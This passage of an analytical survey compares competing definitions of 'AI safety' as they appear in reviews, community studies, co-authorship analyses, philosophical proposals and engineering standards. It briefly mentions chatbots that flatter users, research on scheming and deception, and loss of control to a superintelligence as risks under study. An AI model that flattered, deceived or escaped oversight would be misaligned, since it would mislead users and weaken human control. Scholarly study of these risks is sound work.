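*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) later filled part of the gap by adding 1,397 papers from individual researchers and a list of organisations including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. This brought the safety collection to 1,780 papers, up to July 2025. The study compared them with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences.

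After the additions, system misspecification became the most common type of risk, ahead of noise and outliers. The change may not be entirely due to the new papers, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had also revised their categories and now allowed each paper up to three. One of them assigned the categories using only titles and abstracts. "Catastrophic" was among the words that appeared in the safety papers but hardly ever in the ethics papers.

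The larger collection still covered much more than extinction. It included work on faulty benchmarks, chatbots that flatter their users, and robots that must touch people safely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh again dropped papers about a single area of use, this time giving safe AI for electrical grids as an example. Yet their new list of risks had a category for particular areas of use, and the category's description mentioned driving.

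They also found that safety and ethics researchers often worked on the same problems but asked different questions about them. On distribution shift, for instance, safety researchers mostly asked whether a system would still perform well when conditions changed, while ethics researchers often asked whether it would still be fair. Loan software trained on applicants in one city could fail in both ways if a bank used it in another.

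The two collections had also become more alike over the years, mainly because the safety papers had moved closer to the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this with software that compares the meaning of texts. They warned that part of the change might come from researchers using AI to write, which makes papers sound alike.

The new collection was also biased, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose many of the papers by who wrote them, and several of the organisations on their list exist because of concern about existential risk. They still left out blog posts, so even this collection didn't cover the forums.

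### A study of the community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University studied people in the field. They described an "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and traced it to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examines four of the AI safety community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper calls its study an ethnography, meaning research that describes a group by observing what its members do.

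In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained how the work began. The team started in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried that funded longtermist projects. Many of the people the team came across had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and many worked at technology companies. They had often read the same books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. These people published research on web forums without peer review and built on one another's ideas very quickly.

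Ahmed and colleagues found that people in AI safety were generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events" caused by machine learning systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote this as evidence that the narrow sense, or something close to it, is common in practice.

As with the review, the result depended partly on who was studied. A team that starts with a longtermist fund and looks for people interested in existential risk will find people who worry about long-term catastrophe. On the podcast, Ahmed distinguished "the community that calls itself AI safety" from researchers who had worked on making AI safe for years before that community existed, on problems such as biased hiring software.

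*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts, has the same limitation. The interviewer asked them which research would reduce existential risk the most and what mistakes "the AI safety community" had made. The questions assume that preventing existential catastrophe is that community's purpose, so the answers can't show whether it is.

The Princeton study and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review can both be right. Most research that makes AI safer may be about everyday failures, while the people who call themselves the AI safety community care most about catastrophe, if most of the researchers who study everyday failures don't belong to that community.

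### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested whether safety and ethics researchers belong to separate communities by examining how often they write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove papers that were not really about either subject. Of the 6,442 papers left, they classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed.

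They then drew a network of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had co-written one. They reported that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. They called the divide a "schism" and thought its causes were more social and institutional than intellectual.

Some of Roytburg and Miller's other figures suggest a weaker divide. They counted 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, meaning that these authors' papers contained both safety and ethics terms. The 83.1% figure doesn't seem to treat mixed authors as a separate group. It can be reproduced from two other percentages in the study, which found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2% of ethics researchers', were with their own side. Those percentages imply that for every 1,000 links between two safety authors, there were about 773 between two ethics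 authors and 361 between the sides. Links within a side then make up 1,773 of 2,134, which is 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller must have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned them to one side or the other. If they left them out, the figure exaggerates the separation.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors could connect in five steps or fewer:

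| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Both in safety | 23.6% |
| Both in ethics | 15.0% |
| One in each | 16.9% |

When the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random among the authors, 21.5% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 16.9% under the real labels, which shows some separation between the groups. But an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to have a short chain to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, so ethics researchers seem to have been loosely connected to each other as well as to safety researchers.

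They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains between the two sides, and took this as a sign that contact depended on a few people. With the labels shuffled, the figure was still 53%, so most of that dependence must come from the shape of the whole network, in which a few people write with many others.

Roytburg and Miller's definitions limit what their study can show about the name. They told the language model that AI safety was about making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved, and that AI ethics included bias, privacy and accountability. A paper on racial bias therefore counted as ethics by definition. They also excluded papers that merely applied AI to another field, which would have removed much of the research on driving here too.

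### Counting with a narrower definition

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, used a definition closer to the narrow sense. They had a language model classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 from their titles and abstracts. They reserved "AI safety" for research on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and put research on the robustness of more limited systems in a separate class, "reliability". Many of the papers on noisy data that dominated Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review would have gone into that class.

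| Subject of a paper | *AI Safety for Everyone* | Roytburg and Miller | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with noisy data | Safety, and the largest group | Safety, if the AI is advanced | Reliability, unless the system is highly capable |
| Racial bias | Safety only if it passes the search and screening | Ethics | Ethics |
| A method that suits only cars | Left out | Left out if it merely applies AI | Not safety, unless the system is highly capable |

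By this definition, the share of papers about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook the share about ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro argue that the field decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and leaves out harm to Black people.

Their definition partly explains this result. The language model had to put each paper in a single class, and the instructions listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias could hardly have counted as safety, however its authors described it. A safety paper could still have mentioned race, but the model was given only the abstract, which has little room for secondary topics.

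Silva and Oduro also checked how all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their class, described the harm. Only 3 used the language of safety. This is better evidence about how researchers use the word, because it doesn't depend on first sorting the papers into safety and ethics. It suggests that people who study racial harm rarely call it a safety problem, but it doesn't show why. They may think "safety" is the wrong word, or they may just use the terms that are usual at the conferences where they publish.

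Companies' published safety frameworks, which set out when a company must add safeguards to its most advanced models, divide harms in much the same way. Silva and Oduro report that most focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set no threshold for discrimination. They found two exceptions: the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the AI company Cohere's covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

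*Brainrot* (2026), which surveyed research on generative AI, reports instead that "information hazards" were the dominant safety topic at leading AI conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use that term for the risk that an AI system reveals private or dangerous information. *Brainrot* also treats addiction and the loss of skills as safety risks, and found only 10 articles on such threats among 18,000 in 2025. This gap would not show up in a study that excluded addiction to chatbots from AI safety.

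### What the public understands

None of these studies asked the public or AI researchers at large what they take "AI safety" to mean. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worried that the public would misunderstand the field, but they studied papers, not public opinion. One host of Overthink thought the average person who hears "AI" and "safety" together imagines a film in which a machine runs amok. That is only an impression, and someone who rides in a robotaxi every day might think first of road safety.

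A survey could test this by asking people whether AI safety covers cases such as a robotaxi crash, a biased hiring program and an AI that wipes out humanity. Ideally, it would leave the term undefined. If it defined AI safety as reducing harm from AI, most people would probably include the crash, but their answers would show only that they had understood the definition.

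## Proposals for what the term should mean, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 several philosophers and engineers addressed how people ought to use "AI safety", rather than how they already used it. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini made the most detailed case. They defended the broad sense, which they called the Safety Conception, against the Catastrophic Conception, which is close to the narrow sense, and the Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

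Under the Engineering Conception, a project belongs to AI safety to the extent that it uses engineers' methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. This would include testing whether a car's vision software copes with fog, but not a philosopher's argument that intelligent agents would have reason to seek power or a proposal to license AI models based on the computing power used to train them, even though both of those projects aim to prevent harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the conception has to be about methods, because if it meant only that AI safety aims to prevent harm, as safety engineering does, it would be the same as the Safety Conception.

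*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), a report first issued in 2023, argues that alignment is neither enough for safety nor part of it, because safety engineers ask what harm a system could do while meeting its specification. A car that keeps to the speed its owner has set meets its specification, but it still needs a separate function that brakes when somebody steps into the road. An alignment researcher could reply that the owner doesn't want to hit anybody either, so a car that does isn't aligned. The engineers and the alignment researcher would agree that the car should brake, but disagree about whether "what the owner wants" means the written requirements or everything the owner cares about.

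### Choosing a concept by its usefulness

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "conceptual engineering", which means assessing concepts and trying to improve them. A hospital does something similar when it defines "emergency". It looks for a definition that gets the right patients seen quickly, because it can't settle whether a broken finger counts by checking a dictionary.

They wanted a concept of AI safety to explain why the field's standard research programmes belong to one field and to help reduce the harm that AI causes. They thought the definition influenced which projects received money and which experts advised governments, and that these decisions affected how much harm AI did.

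The proposal has to explain existing research, which keeps it close to ordinary usage, since a concept that strayed too far would describe a different subject. It might still turn out to exclude some work that people had always called AI safety and to make central some work that they had left out.

### Explaining what the field has in common

The field includes both philosophical work on whether agents would seek power and work on software that flags unusual inputs to a model. These have little in common as research, but under the Safety Conception they belong together because people do both to prevent harm from AI.

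Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Catastrophic Conception explains less. Most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods don't depend on the size of the harm. For example, a language model can write hate speech and give bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A field that covered only the bomb-making instructions would study half of one problem. They also think that many catastrophes would be larger versions of familiar harms. For example, AI that undermines democratic processes could end up permanently depriving people of political power.

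Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers supports the point about methods. Although they defined safety narrowly, 72% of the 2,182 papers they counted as safety research were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Researchers can use all three against small harms as well as large ones.

The argument is weaker if the Catastrophic Conception sorts projects by their aims, as the Safety Conception does. An interpretability experiment on a present-day chatbot would then belong to the field if the researcher hoped it would help prevent a later catastrophe. The Catastrophic Conception would also unify the field, since everything in it would have the same goal. It would still separate the field from researchers who use the same methods against smaller harms, which is a real loss.

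How well the Catastrophic Conception fits also depends heavily on which research counts as standard. It fits MIRI's publications and the Alignment Forum much better than it fits the technical papers in academic databases.

### Reducing harm

For the practical purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three versions of the research community. In the "Safe Scenario", it ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and governments consult anyone who knows how to prevent harm from AI. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", only preventing future catastrophes counts. In the "Engineering Scenario", projects must use engineering methods, and only engineers advise governments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safe Scenario would probably reduce harm the most, because the other two rule out some good projects and useful experts from the start.

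Harding and Kirk-Giannini give further reasons for doubting the Catastrophic Scenario. Technical work is easier to do and assess on existing systems, but researchers who justify it as catastrophe prevention must also assume that its lessons will carry over to future systems. Two teams could run almost the same experiment, and only the team that added a paragraph about future AI would count as doing AI safety. People who already accept the Catastrophic Conception are the most likely to add that paragraph, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini see the requirement as a form of gatekeeping.

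The Safety Conception also limits which projects count as AI safety, though less strictly. A project must aim to reduce harm, so a team that makes a model more robust purely to sell more copies is not doing AI safety, even if its results prevent accidents.

A larger weakness is that projects in the Safe Scenario are ranked on merit by assumption. A field that always funded whatever prevented the most harm would do well, but adopting a broad definition doesn't create such a field. The British government published a broad definition in 2023 but kept a narrow agenda. Reviewers may favour projects whose results they can measure soon. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves remark that work on existing systems is easier to assess, which is a reason to expect this bias.

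An example with invented numbers shows when a separate field could do better than a broad one. Suppose a broad field awards 100 grants a year, and the best split would be 40 for preventing catastrophes and 60 for everything else. Its reviewers like quick results, so they give catastrophe research only 10. Reserving 30 grants for a separate field of catastrophe research would bring the split closer to the best one. But if the best split were 5 and 95, 25 of those grants would be better spent elsewhere. The case for protecting a subject depends both on how biased the reviewers are and on how many grants the subject should get.

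A merged field could neglect some dangers of highly capable AI. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, or 1.3% of their safety papers, on the control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks. That figure understates the total effort, because they counted only conference papers and gave each one a single main topic, so the 28 exclude interpretability papers that might also help to detect deception. Still, if papers selected for their connection with highly capable systems include so few on these subjects, a merged field might not produce more.

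Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipated the worry that catastrophe research would lose out. They replied that in a broad field, such research would no longer get priority automatically but would still come first if it prevented the most harm, which they suspected it would not. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks catastrophe research should get priority whatever its merits, but it doesn't address the concern that the research deserves priority and real reviewers would overlook it.

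They would put the Safety Conception into practice by merging institutions. They say research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences, AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders should be open to work that doesn't mention catastrophe. Silva and Oduro's results show why shared conferences might help. Some papers in their collection found that toxic-language filters and alignment training harmed speakers of African American English. Safety measures caused these harms, but the papers presented them as matters of ethics, so a safety researcher who read only about safety might never learn of them.

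### A separate discipline for existential risk

Harding and Kirk-Giannini extend their argument to any separate discipline that deals only with existential risk from advanced AI, "regardless of what label it gives this discipline". Their objection would therefore also apply to a field called "AI existential safety", even though that name leaves "AI safety" with its broad meaning. They agree with Critch about what "AI safety" means, but reject the separation between fields that "AI existential safety" could help to establish.

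Whether they disagree in practice depends on what "separate" means. Critch's November 2020 definition made existential safety a part of AI safety, and part of a field can have its own name without becoming a separate field. Earthquake engineering has its own name and conferences, but it is still part of structural engineering, and people still expect buildings to withstand other hazards. The Future of Life Institute's safety index also treats existential safety as a part of AI safety.

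Harding and Kirk-Giannini also allow a project to belong to several disciplines. They count as a discipline any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who study a subject, whether or not it has university departments. By that standard, existential safety could be a discipline inside AI safety, and its members could publish in both. Their objection is strongest against a community that keeps its own conferences, funders and government advisers and has little contact with anyone else. A community could organise its research that way under any name.

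### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, instead described how the meaning of "safety" had expanded and declined to say whether the expansion was good. They borrowed the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 to describe the gradual widening of concepts connected with harm.

Haslam distinguished two directions of creep, and "bullying" shows both. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and directed at someone weaker. It crept downward, or "vertically", when people applied it to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act between equals, and outward, or "horizontally", when they applied it to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work or tormenting somebody online.

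Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' definition of "safety", which covers only harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the word has crept outward to include existential risk and systemic injustices, such as biased hiring software and the erosion of democracy. They say it has also crept downward, from severe psychological injury, such as trauma, to milder effects on mood and wellbeing, such as the anxiety that a manipulative chatbot might cause. They attribute much of this to the technology. Unlike a factory press, a chatbot can adapt what it writes to one lonely user while talking to millions of others.

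It is odd to class extinction as a new kind of harm, because engineers have always counted deaths as harm. Fearnley and Habli explain that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's ability to create value and meaning, which fits Bostrom's wider definition. Extinction itself is new in its scale and in how speculative its causes are.

They see two benefits in the expansion:

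- **Broader risk management.** People who assess an AI system look beyond its software to its users and its effects on society, and can see how different risks combine.
- **Clearer safety cases.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice began in Britain's nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. When "safety" can refer to so many harms, developers have to specify which ones they mean.

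The second benefit arises because the word has become less informative on its own. But a developer that names the harms may still name too few. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines safety cases for advanced AI from a safety engineering viewpoint, discusses a definition of catastrophe that involves "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". It points out that this definition leaves out the harm a chatbot can do by flattering its users, which might reinforce their prejudices or damage their mental health.

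Fearnley and Habli also list drawbacks. Researchers quarrel over what belongs to the field, and some who work on everyday safety don't want to be associated with longtermism. The field may also take on more than it can handle. The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking America's workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs.

The last drawback is "safetywashing", or presenting ordinary improvements in an AI system as progress on safety. A company might report a better score on a test of factual accuracy as a safety gain when its new model simply knows more. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the same word to argue against the narrow sense, because they fear that companies could talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation of what they sell now. Companies could safetywash under either definition, so the risk is a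 poor reason for choosing between them.

### Two histories of the same name

In Fearnley and Habli's history, the engineers' meaning came before the concern about extinction. Krueger gives the opposite order in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, where people worried about extinction broadened their subject to include car crashes. Two other papers also place the concern about advanced AI first. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) trace the field's early concerns to discussions of AGI and superintelligence that became prominent in the mid-2000s. Roytburg and Miller trace this concern to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with turning their philosophical worries into a technical agenda.

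Both histories can be true because they trace different terms. Fearnley and Habli trace the word "safety", which engineers used long before anybody worried about superintelligence. Krueger traces "AI safety" as the name of a community that formed around the fear of extinction. An engineer who meets that community sees extinction as the new addition, while someone who had supported MIRI since its early days saw self-driving cars that way. In Haslam's terms, including those cars would be downward creep, since a crash is much milder than human extinction.

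Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular. They compare engineering standards and textbooks with statements about AI made mostly since 2020. This shows that the two groups mean different things by "safety", but not that either group changed how it uses the word. To show creep within one community, they would need to compare that community's older and newer statements. Yampolskiy's earlier work had also brought the two traditions together.

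The difference matters when people appeal to history to settle what the term should mean. An engineer can say that "safety" always included car crashes, and a longtime member of the AI safety community can say that the field was always about preventing extinction. Each is right about their own tradition, but neither group has to change its usage because of the other's history.

### Which harms can engineers assess?

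Earlier in 2025, Fearnley, Habli and eight colleagues proposed in *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) that AI safety should cover psychological harm as well as physical harm, but not systemic harm such as discrimination. They would leave systemic harm to "ethical AI", a wider category that also includes political, cultural and economic harm.

They took social media as a precedent. After evidence linked it to depression and eating disorders, Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defined harm as "physical or psychological". They also cited Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients for Britain's National Health Service. A study of Dora warned that if Dora handled all the easy consultations, clinicians would see only difficult cases and might burn out sooner. Exhausted clinicians make more mistakes, so the psychological harm could also lead to physical harm.

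Safety engineers could assess such risks with tools they already have, such as the "bow-tie" diagram. An engineer writes the unwanted event in the middle, for example a chatbot producing abusive text. The causes go on the left, such as developers failing to monitor the system, and the consequences go on the right, such as a user's distress. In between, the engineer adds measures to prevent the event or limit the damage. Fearnley and colleagues counted even frustration and sadness as psychological harm. But a chatbot that sometimes annoys people could still be safe, because only an unacceptable risk makes a system unsafe.

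They excluded systemic harm mainly for practical reasons. Such harm is often indirect, develops over many years and depends on politics and culture, so engineers can't easily estimate its likelihood or test for it before release. This argument is good for the slow erosion of democracy but weaker for a biased hiring program. An auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicants' names. If the program chose 300 applicants with one kind of name for interview and only 200 with the other, the auditor would have measured the bias without waiting to see its effects on society.

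The definition may also end up covering discrimination because of its psychological effects. Fearnley and colleagues themselves suggest that people probably suffered psychologically when AI systems falsely accused them of debt or led to their wrongful arrest. Applicants whom a biased program keeps rejecting could suffer in the same way. Extinction after a loss of control to a superintelligence would be physical harm, so the definition includes it, but it would be even harder to test for than discrimination.

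### Safety and security

Lin and colleagues at Ohio State University proposed dividing the subject by intent, so that AI safety would deal with unintended harm and AI security with deliberate attacks.

Suppose Alice sends Bob the digits 4, 1 and 7, followed by their sum, 12. If noise on the line changes the 7 to a 9, the digits no longer add up to 12, and Bob notices. This checksum protects against accidents. But an attacker, Eve, can change the 4 to a 9 and the sum to 17, and Bob will suspect nothing. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. Accidents and attacks can damage a message in the same way, but they call for different defences.

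Coping with a sudden downpour is a safety problem for a self-driving car, while resisting a hacker who fakes its GPS signal is a security problem. Safety and security problems often interact, since a hacker who takes over a car can make it crash. Lin and colleagues put bias, accidents and existential threats under safety, so their definition is nearly as broad as the Safety Conception, but it leaves out deliberate attacks. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, includes malicious use.

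Intent doesn't settle whether every harm is a safety or a security problem. Suppose a terrorist asks a freely available model how to make a poison, and it answers. The harm is intended, so it isn't an accident, but it also falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of security, because nobody has tampered with the model's data, algorithms or operations. Elsewhere they sensibly treat deliberate misuse as a security problem, but that goes beyond their definition. Under their scheme, the research on loss of control at Britain's AI Security Institute would mostly count as safety, despite the institute's name.

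*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, adopts Lin and colleagues' definitions and adds that a well-aligned model can still behave unsafely once developers connect it to tools and give it a memory. Engineers had already made a similar distinction. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) treated unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event, and noted that some harm is neither. A surgeon, for example, cuts a patient on purpose and with good reason.

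### The technology or its use

In February 2025, during the week of the Paris summit, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed giving up the term "AI safety". He argued in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, and that only its applications can be. He preferred "responsible AI" because it puts the responsibility on the people who build and use those applications. An aeroplane, unlike a laptop, can be unsafe in itself, since a badly built one is dangerous even with a skilled pilot.

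Some who keep the word "safety" agree that it depends on use. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting about openness in AI, defines safety broadly as the absence of harm to people or the environment, but says nobody can assure it without considering an intended use, because a school and a hospital tolerate different risks. Habli defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and adds that general-purpose models are hard to assess because their developers often avoid saying exactly what they are for, and the companies that use them often can't examine the model or its training data.

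Ng's laptop comparison suits a tool that does nothing until somebody gives it a job, but not the systems that people worried about loss of control have in mind. If training gave an AI system goals that its developers never intended, the fault would lie in how they had built it, as with the aeroplane. Ng dismissed such fears as science fiction, so the proposal to change the name rests partly on a judgement about the risk.

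*Astra* (2026), a taxonomy from India, reverses the narrow sense most directly. It sorts the AI safety risks of the country's digital public services, such as schools and lending, into 37 classes, and leaves out existential and catastrophic risks because they "remain speculative in India's current deployment landscape". The paper has "AI Safety" in its title but excludes the risk that others think the phrase means, though the exclusion only limits the scope of this taxonomy and is not a general definition of the term.

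### Four cases

All the definitions cover self-driving cars except the strict form of the Catastrophic Conception, which excludes all smaller harms. That is more agreement than the remark Critch reported would lead a reader to expect. None of them covers work that merely helps a car find its way, so "navigation" in the table is assumed to include avoiding crashes. The chatbot is also assumed to cause harm by accident.

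| Definition of AI safety | Self-driving navigation | Biased hiring system | Chatbot that harms a user's mental health | Loss of control to a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic Conception (strict) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Engineering Conception | Yes | Only work that uses engineering methods | Only work that uses engineering methods | Technical work, but not philosophy |
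| Engineers' definition before the creep that Fearnley and Habli describe | Yes | No | Only severe injury, such as trauma | Deaths count, but the risk was not a traditional concern |
| Fearnley and colleagues | Yes | Not as discrimination, though applicants' distress could count | Yes | Yes, if it harms people physically or psychologically |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes, unless an attacker causes the crash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
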